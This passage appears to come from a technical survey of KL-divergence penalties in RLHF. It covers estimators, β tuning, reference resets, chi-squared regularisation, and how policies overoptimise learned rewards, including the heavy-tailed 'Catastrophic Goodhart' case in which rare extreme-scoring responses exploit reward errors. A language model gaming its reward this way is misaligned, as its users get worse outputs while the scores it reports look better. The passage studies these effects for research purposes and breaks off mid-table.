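The noisy labels disagreed with the gold model 34% of the time. With the two larger reward models and noise-free labels, the square-root form fitted significantly better than the plain logarithm, with R² between 0.97 and 0.99. The data therefore clearly show that returns from extra comparisons diminish quickly, but give weaker support for the square root. Results were almost the same when the researchers applied the reweighting formula to the 8,192 sampled responses instead of using best-of-N.

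Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies in these experiments. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimise, so a limit of 8 nats for best-of-n can't be carried over to an RLHF run. Aouad and colleagues also chose N by looking at the gold reward, which a developer could not do, and fitted the height of each peak rather than the divergence at which it occurred. Their experiments therefore only indirectly support the rule that the KL budget should grow with ln M.

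### Losing what the starting policy could do

A policy that drifts too far can also lose abilities that its current training doesn't reward. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) trained five open language models for safety, four of them from the Qwen2.5 series with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned the models on the grade-school problems in GSM8K, with no KL penalty and a wide range of learning rates. Safety and helpfulness scores both fell as the models moved away from their safety-trained versions, though the larger models lost less. At a KL divergence of about 0.3 nats per token, helpfulness dropped sharply in all the models.

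This threshold is for fine-tuning on mathematics, and preference training may have a different one. At 0.3 nats per token, a 200-token answer has a total divergence of 60 nats. Ziegler and colleagues' cheerful continuations exceeded the threshold per token, but they were so short that their total divergence was only about 10 nats. Labellers preferred them to the starting model's continuations 88% of the time. So a safe divergence per token probably depends on response length and on what the training rewards.

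Robotics provides a more controlled test of removing the penalty. In *XQCfD*, Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms and hands on 11 tasks, such as opening a door or stacking cubes. The policy first learned to imitate expert demonstrations, usually 200 per task, and then improved through reinforcement learning with a KL penalty towards the imitation policy. The reward was success at the task, so the experiment used no human preferences or learned reward model.

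In one experiment, replacing the KL penalty with an ordinary entropy bonus made the policy completely unlearn its skill in 6 of the 11 tasks, and it did not recover. In the other five, the initial imitation policy had a low success rate, so there was little skill to lose.

Palenicek and colleagues attribute this kind of unlearning to the network that estimates the value of each action. Its estimates are poor early in training, so a policy trained on them replaces good behaviour with actions that the network overrates. A reward model fitted to too few comparisons can mislead a language model in the same way. But the robots could try the overrated actions and observe the results, and Palenicek and colleagues found it unclear why the policies still didn't recover.

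In experiments on three tasks, a weaker penalty caused a larger drop in performance when reinforcement learning began but allowed more improvement later. A strong penalty limited the policy's improvement when the demonstrations had produced a weak starting point.

### Diversity and calibration

Preference training usually makes a language model's answers less varied. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) summarises earlier findings that RLHF reduces variety both among answers to the same prompt and across prompts, and that the drop is steepest with DPO. Calibration also tends to get worse, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found when they compared models before and after instruction tuning. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), benchmarks that give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer are partly responsible, because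 they make guessing the better strategy. A KL penalty would not remove that incentive.

Researchers disagree about whether the penalty protects variety or reduces it. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that developers commonly add the penalty to preserve some of the original model's diversity, but also cites earlier work that blames the penalty for the loss. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, take the second view. Their complaint is that the KL penalty gives the same weight, β, to two separate goals: variety and closeness to the reference. They give variety its own weight, α, and the best policy becomes

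π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(β/α) · exp( r(x, y) / α )

When α equals β, the policy follows the usual reweighting formula. Suppose that 80% of people prefer response A to response B, the reward model is accurate, and the reference policy gives both responses equal probability. At α = β = 0.1, the policy chooses A 99.9999% of the time. Raising α to 0.2 reduces this to 99.9%, and at α = 1 the policy reproduces the 80/20 split.

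The two views are compatible. The KL penalty preserves more variety than having no penalty, but a developer who uses it to get more variety must also stay closer to the reference. A penalty with separate weights for variety and closeness to the reference removes that constraint.

Slocum and colleagues tested their method on the language model Mistral-7B with two sets of multiple-choice questions, TruthfulQA and MMLU. After DPO with β = 0.1, the model was clearly less well calibrated than before. Raising α soon made its calibration better than the starting model's, at about the same accuracy. They also asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. The DPO model often gave the doctor the same name and relationship to the patient, while their method produced more varied stories.

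The extra variety came with worse results on easy and medium mathematics problems, where DPO did best. On the hardest GSM8K problems, where a model had 128 attempts and needed only one correct answer, Slocum and colleagues' method beat DPO by 10%. Some concentration may also be useful because labels are noisy. In the comparisons used for the chat experiments, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of this was probably random error. If so, a policy that favours the majority by more than the raw percentages averages out some of that error. Slocum and colleagues varied α but kept β at 0.1, so their results don't show how calibration changes with the ordinary KL penalty.

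Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, did vary the penalty, though they measured the narrowing of opinions and not calibration. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six such pairs, they trained one copy of Llama-3.1 towards each side. They fitted reward models to unanimous labels and then trained policies at eight values of β. The table averages the 12 runs at each value, on questions that were not in the training data:

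| β | Questions on which the policy favours the trained side | Probability on the two answer letters | Usable free-text answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 52% | 41% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 13% | 69% |
| 0.05 | 69% | 20% | 82% |
| 0.02 | 90% | 41% | 86% |
| 0.01 | 91% | 36% | 91% |
| 0.005 | 96% | 29% | 87% |
| 0.002 | 86% | 41% | 66% |
| 0.001 | 92% | 41% | 67% |

Because the training covered both sides of each pair, the average before training was balanced. At β = 0.2, the policies mostly kept the original model's leanings. At β = 0.02 and below, they nearly always favoured the trained side. Answers in the model's own words followed the same trend, although training used only multiple-choice questions. On a scale where 4 is balanced and 7 is fully towards the trained side, the average score rose from 4.42 at β = 0.2 to 5.50 at β = 0.02 and 6.16 at β = 0.001.

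The percentages reflect only which answer is more probable, so a 55/45 split and a 99/1 split count the same. The policies also put less than half their probability on the two answer letters at every β. A likely reason is that Dierking and colleagues calculated the reward and the penalty only from the relative probabilities of the permitted answers, so probability could move to other text without any penalty.

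Disagreement in the labels made a difference only when it was large. At β = 0.001, the policies favoured the majority's side on 93% of questions when 25% of the labels were reversed, and on 70% when 45% were reversed. The reward models largely explain the drop, since they scored the majority's side higher on nearly every question at 25% but were close to chance at 45%.

When Dierking and colleagues instead trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO, again on unanimous labels, the policies almost always favoured the trained side at every β. This is expected, since the margin that best fits unanimous labels under the DPO loss is infinite at any β. The reward models in the RLHF runs had finite margins, typically between 0.08 and 0.50, so β could still limit the policy. But the two experiments used different language models, so the loss may not be the only reason for the different results.

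Dierking and colleagues also tested whether a policy could still argue for the opposite side when a prompt asked it to. On multiple-choice questions, this ability declined faster when the penalty was weaker. With DPO, the share of questions on which the policy followed instructions for both sides fell below 25% at β = 0.05 but stayed above 80% at β = 2.

A stronger penalty brought no such benefit in the RLHF policies' free-text answers. On a scale where 7 means the policy fully followed the requested side, the original model scored 6.28. By the end of training, the score had fallen to 5.38 with the weaker penalty (β = 0.001) and to 4.31 with the stronger one (β = 0.1). At every β, the score fell further with longer training.

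## How the penalty is computed, tuned and anchored

Calculating the KL divergence exactly would require adding up a term for every response the policy could write. Ziegler and colleagues' continuations were only 24 tokens long, but a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10¹¹³ of them. Training programs therefore estimate the divergence from sampled responses. How well the penalty restrains the policy depends on this estimate, where the estimate enters the training step, the value of β, and which earlier policy serves as the anchor.

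### Estimating the divergence from samples

In the usual procedure, which Lambert describes, the program samples a response from the policy, calculates the log-probability of each token under both the policy and the reference, and adds up the differences. The average over many responses approaches the true divergence. Developers also watch this number during training, because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model.

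A single response gives a noisy estimate. It can even be negative, as *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) points out, although a KL divergence never is. That work proposes a Rao–Blackwellised estimator, which reduces noise by replacing part of the sampling with an exact average. Most training programs use simpler formulas. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, explained why half the squared log-ratio is a good though biased estimate, and how to remove the bias while keeping the noise low. For a sampled token y, the three common estimators are

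k1 = ln( π(y) / π₀(y) )

k2 = ½ · [ ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ]²

k3 = π₀(y) / π(y) − 1 + ln( π(y) / π₀(y) )

Suppose there are only two possible tokens. The policy gives each of them a probability of 0.5, while the reference gives A 0.25 and B 0.75:

| Sampled token | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (policy 0.5, reference 0.25) | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| B (policy 0.5, reference 0.75) | −0.41 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
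| Average over the policy's samples | 0.144 | 0.161 | 0.144 |

The true divergence is 0.144 nats. The k1 estimate matches this on average, but it swings between −0.41 and 0.69. The k2 estimate varies less but is slightly too high on average. The k3 estimate also varies less than k1, and it is right on average because the term it adds to k1, π₀(y)/π(y) − 1, averages zero over the policy's samples.

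This advantage depends on the two models being similar. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.01 and the reference gives it 0.5, k1 is −3.9 and k3 is 45 on the rare occasions when the policy samples that token. In *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that k3 can have infinite variance when the models' distributions differ greatly in their tails, but their main point is that a good estimate of the divergence can still be a bad training signal.

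### In the reward or in the loss

A developer can include the KL estimate in the reward by subtracting β times the estimate from the response's score. The training step then treats the estimate as a fixed number, like the score. RLHF with PPO usually handles k1 this way. Alternatively, the developer can add β times the estimate to the loss and differentiate it with respect to the policy's parameters. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and scores each one relative to the group, does this with k3. GRPO is the algorithm used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

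Liu and colleagues compare these options by calculating how strongly each one changes the log-probability of a sampled response. The penalty lowers the log-probability with a strength of β · c when c is positive, and raises it when c is negative. They treat the whole response as a single choice and assume it comes from the current policy.

1. The exact gradient of the KL divergence gives c = ln( π/π₀ ). Differentiating π · ln( π/π₀ ) also produces an extra 1, but this has no effect on average, because the probabilities always add up to 1.
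2. With k1 in the reward, c is k1 itself, which is exactly right.
3. With k2 as a loss, differentiating half the squared log-ratio also gives c = ln( π/π₀ ), so this option matches k1 in the reward.
4. With k3 as a loss, c = 1 − π₀/π. This is close to the right value only when π is close to π₀.
5. With k1 as a loss, c = 1 for every response. The reference has dropped out, and the pushes average zero, so the term adds noise and no pull towards the reference.

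The values of c for a response with a reference probability of 0.25 show how far k3 departs from the exact gradient:

| Policy probability | k1 in reward, or k2 as loss | k3 as loss | k1 as loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.34 | 0.74 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.025 | −2.3 | −9 | 1 |
| 0.0025 | −4.6 | −99 | 1 |

As a loss, k3 pulls too weakly on responses that the policy has come to favour, and far too strongly on those it has nearly abandoned. In fact, its average pull is exactly the gradient of KL(reference, policy), the divergence in the opposite direction from the one in the objective. (Averaging π₀/π over the policy's samples amounts to averaging over the reference's.)

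Using k3 as a loss weakens the protection against errors in the reward. Suppose the reference gives a response a probability of 0.001, and all other responses have equal scores. Under the intended penalty, the response reaches a probability of 50% when its score exceeds the others by 6.9β. With k3 as a loss, a lead of about 2β is enough, even if the reference probability is one in a billion. But k3 does more to keep the policy from dropping responses that the reference often gives.

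Liu and colleagues tested these options by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on about 7,300 mathematics problems with β = 0.5. With k1 as a loss, the training curves were almost indistinguishable from those without a penalty. As losses, k2 and k3 both restrained the policy, but k2 kept it closer to the reference and rewards varied less. Because the rewards came from checking answers, the experiment tested how strongly the penalty restrains the policy, but not whether it prevents overoptimisation of a learned reward.

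Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared k1 and k3 on larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, also trained on mathematics problems:

| Estimator and position | Gradient of the whole-response KL | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward | Unbiased | Stable |
| k1 as loss | Biased | Unstable |
| k3 in reward | Biased | Collapsed |
| k3 as loss | Biased | Stable |

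The unbiased option also gave better results on mathematics and on college science questions outside the training data. Using k1 as a loss led to instability, which Liu and colleagues did not see in their run. Both outcomes are possible when a term adds only noise, since β sets the size of the noise, and the noise's effect depends on the model and the batch. For Qwen2.5-7B, training became unstable at β = 0.1 and 1, but not at 0.05 or 0.3.

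The collapse with k3 in the reward probably has a different cause. The k3 estimate is positive whether the policy uses a token more often or less often than the reference does. Subtracting it from the reward therefore also discourages tokens that the policy has almost stopped using, which pushes their probabilities even further from the reference.

In practice, the match between k2 as a loss and k1 in the reward can fail for two reasons. First, many programs calculate the estimates token by token, so the loss term for one token leaves out that token's effect on the divergence later in the response, which a penalty in the reward can include. Second, developers often reuse a batch for several updates, so the responses come from a slightly older policy. PPO corrects for this by reweighting the reward, including any penalty in it. According to Liu and colleagues, a separate loss term needs its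 own correction, which implementations commonly leave out.

### Clipping the log-ratio

A few responses can have extreme log-ratios, so some developers clip the log-ratios. They choose a threshold τ, then replace any log-ratio above τ with τ and any below −τ with −τ. Clipping makes the estimate less variable but also changes the quantity being estimated.

Suppose 95% of a policy's responses have a log-ratio of 2 and the other 5% have a log-ratio of 20. The true divergence is 2.9 nats. With τ = 5, the estimate approaches 2.15, and more samples won't recover the missing 0.75. That shortfall comes entirely from the responses whose probability has grown the most.

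Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derive an upper limit on the gap between the penalised objective measured on a sample and its true value. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Apart from errors in the reward model, the limit has two parts:

- sampling noise, which is proportional to 1 + 2βτ and shrinks as the number of prompts grows
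- clipping error, which is β times the average amount by which log-ratios exceed the threshold, and does not shrink with more data

A low threshold reduces the noise and increases the clipping error. To minimise their sum, Tang and colleagues recommend setting τ so that the program clips a particular fraction of the responses. For n prompts with K responses each, and a limit that holds with probability 1 − δ, the fraction is

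2 · [ √( ln(4/δ) / (2n) ) + √( ln(4/δ) / (2nK) ) ]

The rule clips a smaller share of log-ratios as the number of prompts grows. With four responses to each prompt and δ = 0.05, it clips the most extreme 14% for 1,000 prompts and 1.4% for 100,000. Because the rule minimises a worst-case limit, the best threshold in a real run may be different. Tang and colleagues call the rule a heuristic when the developer chooses τ from the same sample.

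Clipping affects both how accurately a developer can measure the objective and what the penalty can prevent during training. A clipped penalty in the reward can change the comparison between two responses by at most 2βτ, which is 1 unit of reward at β = 0.1 and τ = 5. If the reward model wrongly scores one response more than 1 unit above another, the penalty cannot stop the policy from moving towards certainty, however unlikely the preferred response was under the reference. Without clipping, the penalty on a response keeps growing as its probability rises above the reference's.

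### Setting β

The reweighting formula gives one best policy for each β, but training runs don't reliably reach it. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β:

e = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

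new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

The target was 6 nats for the vividly descriptive continuations. If the measured divergence is 9 nats, the relative error is 0.5, which the controller limits to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. If the divergence is 5 nats, the error is −0.17 and β falls by 1.7%. Because of the limit, one noisy measurement can't change β much, but β doubles after 35 measurements in a row that are at least 20% above the target.

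The controller also compensates for the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β, so with a fixed β the policy would move further. A controller would raise β until the divergence returned to the target. But it doesn't measure whether the comparisons justify that target. It would move the policy towards a divergence of 10 nats whether the reward model was trained on 500 comparisons or 50,000.

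Adjusting the penalty coefficient β during training began with PPO, whose original KL-penalty version doubled or halved it to keep the KL divergence near a target. Lambert reports that developers have since returned to a small fixed β or, in many recipes for training on checkable problems, dropped the KL term. Of two training libraries, TRL has deleted its controller for adjusting β, and open-instruct uses a fixed β of 0.05 in the loss.

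The effect of a given β depends on the algorithm. GRPO, as Liu and colleagues describe it, divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation but leaves the KL loss unscaled. If two responses to a prompt score 0.01 above and 0.01 below their average, the division turns these scores into +1 and −1. This makes the reward term a hundred times larger relative to the penalty, even though the reward model gave the two responses almost equal scores. The policy can then become overconfident about near-ties even when β looks reasonable. Some variants of GRPO omit the division.

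Lambert helped develop TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal. He reports that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe sets β to zero. Lambert says checkable rewards are much less prone to overoptimisation than reward models. The success of recipes that use checkable rewards is therefore weak evidence that developers can drop the penalty when they train on learned preferences.

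### Limiting each step and limiting total drift

PPO has a limit of its own, which is separate from the KL penalty. For each token, it compares the new policy with π_t, the recent policy that generated the batch, and maximises the average of

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ), where ρ = π(y) / π_t(y)

Here A is the advantage, which measures how much better the response did than expected. If A is positive, raising the token's probability improves the objective only until ρ reaches 1 + ε. With the common choice ε = 0.2, a token that starts at 50% reaches this limit for the current batch at 60%.

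PPO's clipping prevents sudden jumps, but each batch starts from the new policy, so the limit moves with it. A token that starts with a probability of 1% can grow by a factor of 1.2 per batch and reach about 95% after 25 batches without ever exceeding the limit. The KL penalty restrains this total movement because it is measured against a fixed reference.

Some recent recipes for tool-using agents limit only how far the model drifts from the policy that generated the data. Lambert explains that long tasks and training on partly outdated responses make this drift the more urgent problem. Small numerical differences between the software that generates text and the software that trains the model add to it. In TMax, training became less stable when tasks took more than 10 turns, but not when they took fewer than five. Several of these recipes ignore tokens whose probabilities differ too much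 between the current policy and the one that generated the data, instead of clipping.

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that the two constraints come into conflict as training proceeds. Each update has to stay close to both the recent policy and the original reference. As these two policies move apart, fewer policies are close to both, and the constraints may rule out a good policy that a stable step could reach. Their remedy puts both constraints into one objective:

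average advantage − β · [ α · KL(π, π₀) + (1 − α) · KL(π, π_t) ]

The weight α runs from 0 to 1. He and colleagues prove that this is the same as a single KL penalty towards a blend of the two policies, in proportion to

π₀(y | x)^α · π_t(y | x)^(1 − α)

Suppose the reference gives response A a probability of 1% and response B 99%, and training has since moved both to 50%. With α = 0.1, the blended anchor gives A 39%. The policy can therefore keep most of its gain without the full penalty for moving away from 1%.

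A moving anchor also allows more drift in the long run. If A's advantage over B stays at m, each exact update gives

new log-odds = α · reference log-odds + (1 − α) · current log-odds + m/β

These log-odds settle at the reference log-odds plus m/(αβ). The best policy under an ordinary penalty with coefficient αβ has the same log-odds. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, values He and colleagues used in their ablations, the long-run coefficient is only 0.005. At α = 0 the log-odds have no long-run limit, as with any penalty that measures distance only from the latest policy.

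He and colleagues first added the combined penalty to PPO and trained a model to give helpful answers. A language model judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 88.4% of the time, compared with 80.9% for standard PPO. Using the combined penalty together with PPO's clipping raised the rate to 90.4%.

They then turned the objective into a simpler method, dual-regularized advantage regression (DAR). It trains the policy to imitate its own sampled responses, with a weight for each one:

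weight = ( π₀(y | x) / π_t(y | x) )^α · exp( A/β )

A response gets more weight if it scored well, and less if the policy already gives it much more probability than the reference does. Weights are capped, and a cap of 20 worked best.

With rewards from a large language model, DAR beat the starting model in 92.4% of comparisons, averaged over three tasks, compared with 85.2% for GRPO. Most of the difference came from summaries of Reddit posts, where DAR scored 98.3% and GRPO 83.0%. On harmless dialogue they scored almost the same, 85.8% and 85.5%. DAR's lead was also smaller in the experiment closest to ordinary RLHF, which used a reward model trained on human preferences. On AlpacaEval 2, its length-corrected win rate against the starting model was 54.2%, compared with 52.3% for the best of the other methods.

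These results support the claim that a fixed reference and step-by-step clipping can limit a policy's improvement. They provide less evidence about overconfidence. He et al. also report that DAR earns more reward at a given KL divergence, but they measured DAR's divergence with the blended penalty, which is smaller when the policy is close to a recent version of itself. The comparison therefore doesn't show that DAR earns more reward at the same distance from the original reference.

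Their test of α gives the clearest evidence for keeping some pull towards that reference. Lowering α improved performance and made answers longer, but at α = 0 the answers became unnecessarily long, and 8% of them lacked an end-of-response token.

### Resetting the reference

A developer can also move the anchor in jumps by replacing the reference with the current policy every few hundred steps. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) tested these reference resets against an ordinary KL penalty.

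In theory, resets should only weaken the penalty. If training reaches the best policy in each stage, every stage multiplies the policy's probabilities by exp(r/β) and renormalises them. After k stages the factor is exp(kr/β), the same as after a single stage with the original reference and a coefficient of β/k. Five stages at β = 0.3 should lead to the same policy as one stage at β = 0.06.

Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, with a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model supplying the gold reward. They reset the reference every 200 steps. The table shows how often the gold model preferred a trained model's summary to the one in the dataset:

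| Model | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets did better by 8 to 16 points for three of the models and made no difference for the fourth. For Pythia 1B, the researchers also checked whether a weaker penalty could explain the gain. None of the fixed values of β they tried, from 0.03 to 0.08, did as well as resets. They then kept the original reference and lowered β to β/k in stage k, so that the best policy in every stage was the same as with resets. This declining β did better than a fixed one but worse than resets.

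The learned reward behaved roughly as the theory predicts. After 1,200 steps, a run with resets at β = 0.3 had about the same learned reward as a run without them at β = 0.06, but its gold reward was much higher. The path that training takes must therefore matter, as well as the policy it is heading for. Ackermann and colleagues think long stages lead the policy to regions where small changes in its parameters affect the reward less and the reward model is more accurate. They also produce this effect directly with gradient regularisation. Longer stages generally worked better in their tests but needed many more training steps.

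Resets did not help DPO consistently. They lowered its win rate slightly for both Pythia models and raised it slightly for both Qwen models.

The advantage of resets over a fixed reference also disappeared on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions with preferences from GPT-4.1 Nano. The win rates for the ordinary penalty and for resets were 16.9% and 17.4% with 0.5 billion parameters, 27.6% and 27.1% with 1.5 billion, and 52.8% and 49.2% with 3 billion. In two more repeats of the whole pipeline with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, resets lost once and won once. These runs lasted at most 500 or 1,000 steps and often stopped early, so resets may have had too little time to work.

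Resets also remove the fixed limit on total drift, because the long-run coefficient β/k falls with every stage. The number of stages then determines how far the policy can drift, and choosing that number is as hard as choosing when to stop a run early.

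## Reward errors the penalty does not control, and the alternatives

In theory, the KL penalty lets a developer learn from fewer comparisons. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, calculated how many a learner needs before the penalised objective of its policy is within ε of the best possible value. Earlier analyses gave a number proportional to 1/ε², the same as without a penalty. Zhao and colleagues reduced it to 1/(βε) for small ε, and proved that no algorithm can beat that rate in the worst case. The table leaves out constants and a factor for the complexity of the reward model:

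| Shortfall ε | Earlier rate, 1/ε² | New rate at β = 0.1, 1/(βε) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

The improvement comes from the shape of the penalised objective near its maximum. The objective equals a constant minus β · KL(π, π*), where π* is the best policy, and for small reward errors the KL divergence grows with the square of the error. With two equally good responses, an even reference split and β = 1, a learned margin that is wrong by 0.1 moves the policy to 52.5/47.5 and leaves the objective 0.00125 below its maximum. If the margin is wrong by 0.05, the shortfall is about 0.0003, a quarter as much. The squared error of a reward fitted to n comparisons shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the shortfall does too.

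The result assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward. It also requires rewards to lie in a limited range, because the number of comparisons needed grows exponentially with that range. The reference policy must cover the possible responses well enough for a reward fitted to its samples to generalise to other responses. The learner must also collect comparisons in two stages, first on responses from the reference policy and then on responses from a policy trained on the first batch. Poor coverage increases the number of comparisons needed in the first stage but doesn't multiply the number needed in the second.

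A policy can have no shortfall in this sense and still have much lower true quality than the best policy. Suppose response A is worth 1, response B is worth 0, and the reference policy gives each a 50% chance. At β = 1, the best penalised policy chooses A only 73% of the time, although always choosing A would be better. A larger β reduces the number of comparisons needed partly because it moves the target closer to the reference policy, which a developer can obtain without any comparisons.

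### Heavy-tailed errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what can happen when rewards are unbounded. They treat the learned reward as the sum of true quality and an error. The outcome depends on how quickly very large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. They prove that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

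For example, suppose that a response from the reference policy has a probability of 1/t² of scoring above t, for every t above 1. Scores above 10,000 then have a probability of one in 100 million. A policy that produces such responses 1% of the time, and otherwise copies the reference, has a divergence of

0.01 · ln( 0.01 / 0.00000001 ) + 0.99 · ln 0.99 ≈ 0.138 − 0.010 ≈ 0.13 nats

These responses add at least 100 to the average reward. Rarer and more extreme responses are an even better bargain:

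| Share of responses | Score above | KL from the reference | Added to the average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.13 nats | at least 100 |
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 0.020 nats | at least 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 100,000,000 | 0.0027 nats | at least 10,000 |

The penalty on the first policy is 0.013 units of reward at β = 0.1 and only 13 at β = 100. Raising β further does not help, because a policy further down the table always gains more reward with less divergence. The reweighting formula cannot be used either, because its normaliser Z is infinite at every β. If the extreme scores are errors, the policy is hardly better than the reference, because at least 99% of its responses are the same as before.

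With a light tail, the same strategy produces a large KL divergence. If the probability of scoring above t were e^(−t), giving 1% of the probability to scores above 10,000 would produce a divergence of about 100 nats. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then lowering β raises the true quality of the best policy without limit. They acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice. For instance, a reward model that overrates long answers makes errors that depend on the same features as quality.

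Holding the divergence at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did, may not be safe either. Using a toy model, Kwa and colleagues conjecture that once the average reward is large, a policy gains more reward by making its exploits more extreme than by keeping its ordinary responses good. They also point out that many other kinds of policy earn high rewards, so training might not find the harmful ones.

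One study tested whether real reward models have heavy tails, using two open models with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Both scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and the larger model, Starling-7B-alpha, also scored 16,000 texts written by Llama-2-7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. The study also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored about 1.9 above Llama's average, but it was so improbable under Llama that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13 nats and raise the average reward by only 0.02.

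This is reassuring, but the test covered only two reward models, both from 2023, and light-tailed scores only suggest that the errors are light-tailed. A model with a limited response length has a finite number of possible scores, so a heavy-tailed pattern matters in practice only if it holds over a wide enough range of scores. Capping the reward prevents unlimited scores but not moderate errors, and an error of e still multiplies a response's odds by exp(e/β).

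### A penalty that reflects uncertainty

Even with bounded rewards, the KL penalty can be too small for responses that the data barely cover. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, explain why. A reward model fitted to the reference policy's responses is accurate on average for those responses. Its average error for another policy satisfies

average error under π ≤ √(average of π/π₀ over π's responses) × root-mean-square error under π₀

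The size of this limit depends on the probability ratio itself, whereas the KL divergence averages the ratio's logarithm. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 comparisons for one prompt, with both responses drawn from the reference, and then trains a policy to give one particular response a probability of 10%:

| Reference probability of that response | Expected appearances in the data | KL divergence | Average ratio | Limit on average error, if the error under π₀ is 0.1 |
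|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 200 | 0.14 nats | 1.8 | 0.13 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 0.60 nats | 101 | 1.0 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 1.06 nats | 10,001 | 10 |

Between the last two rows, the response goes from being expected to appear twice to almost certainly not appearing. The possible error grows tenfold, but the KL penalty less than doubles.

Huang and colleagues therefore add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which is half of the average ratio minus 1. They keep the KL term as well, because the chi-squared penalty alone can reduce a response's probability to exactly zero, which would prevent the step from reward to policy that DPO relies on. Repeating the earlier derivation with both penalties gives, at the best policy,

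r(y) = β · φ( π(y) / π₀(y) ) + constant, where φ(z) = z + ln z

Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), puts φ in the DPO loss where DPO has the plain logarithm. For a preferred response a and a rejected response b, the loss is

−ln σ( β · [ φ( π(a)/π₀(a) ) − φ( π(b)/π₀(b) ) ] )

They also clip the margin inside σ to twice the assumed range of rewards, so a pair with unanimous labels stops affecting the policy once its margin reaches that limit.

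The extra z makes a great difference to rare responses. Suppose the reference gives a response a probability of one in a million, its learned score is 2 points above every other response's, and β is 0.1. Under the KL penalty, the best policy produces it 99.8% of the time. With both penalties, its probability rises only to 18 in a million. This helps if the score is wrong, but it also prevents the policy from adopting a rare response that is better.

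The guarantee for χPO concerns true average reward, unlike the theorem of Zhao and colleagues. With a suitable β, χPO falls short of any policy by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n), where C is that policy's average probability ratio to the reference and n is the number of comparisons. The reference has C = 1, so with enough data the trained policy can't be much worse than the reference. DPO's guarantee depends instead on the worst-covered policy that training could reach.

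The proof assumes that the reference policy generated the compared responses, that people follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the policy class contains the best policy under the combined penalty. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve this kind of guarantee if preferences can be circular. The best β depends on C, and therefore on the policy chosen for comparison. They don't know how to find this β from the data.

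They illustrate the difference with four responses. One is safe, with a value of 0.5 and a reference probability of 50%. Two are rare, with a probability of 1/(2n) each. The learner knows that one of these is worth 1 and the other 0, but not which. The fourth response is worth 0 and has the remaining probability.

With n = 1,000 comparisons, there is a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, in which case the learner can only guess. If it guesses wrong, the best policy under the KL penalty at β = 0.05 gives the worthless rare response 96% of its probability and has a true average reward of 0.02, compared with 0.25 for the reference. Under the combined penalty at the same β, the best policy gives that response 0.5% of its probability and has a true average reward of almost 0.5. A larger β would protect the KL-penalised policy, but would also keep it from moving fully to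 the safe response.

Huang and colleagues tested χPO by training Pythia-1B, a small open language model, to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o compared its summaries with those of a baseline. The table shows average win rates over three runs:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
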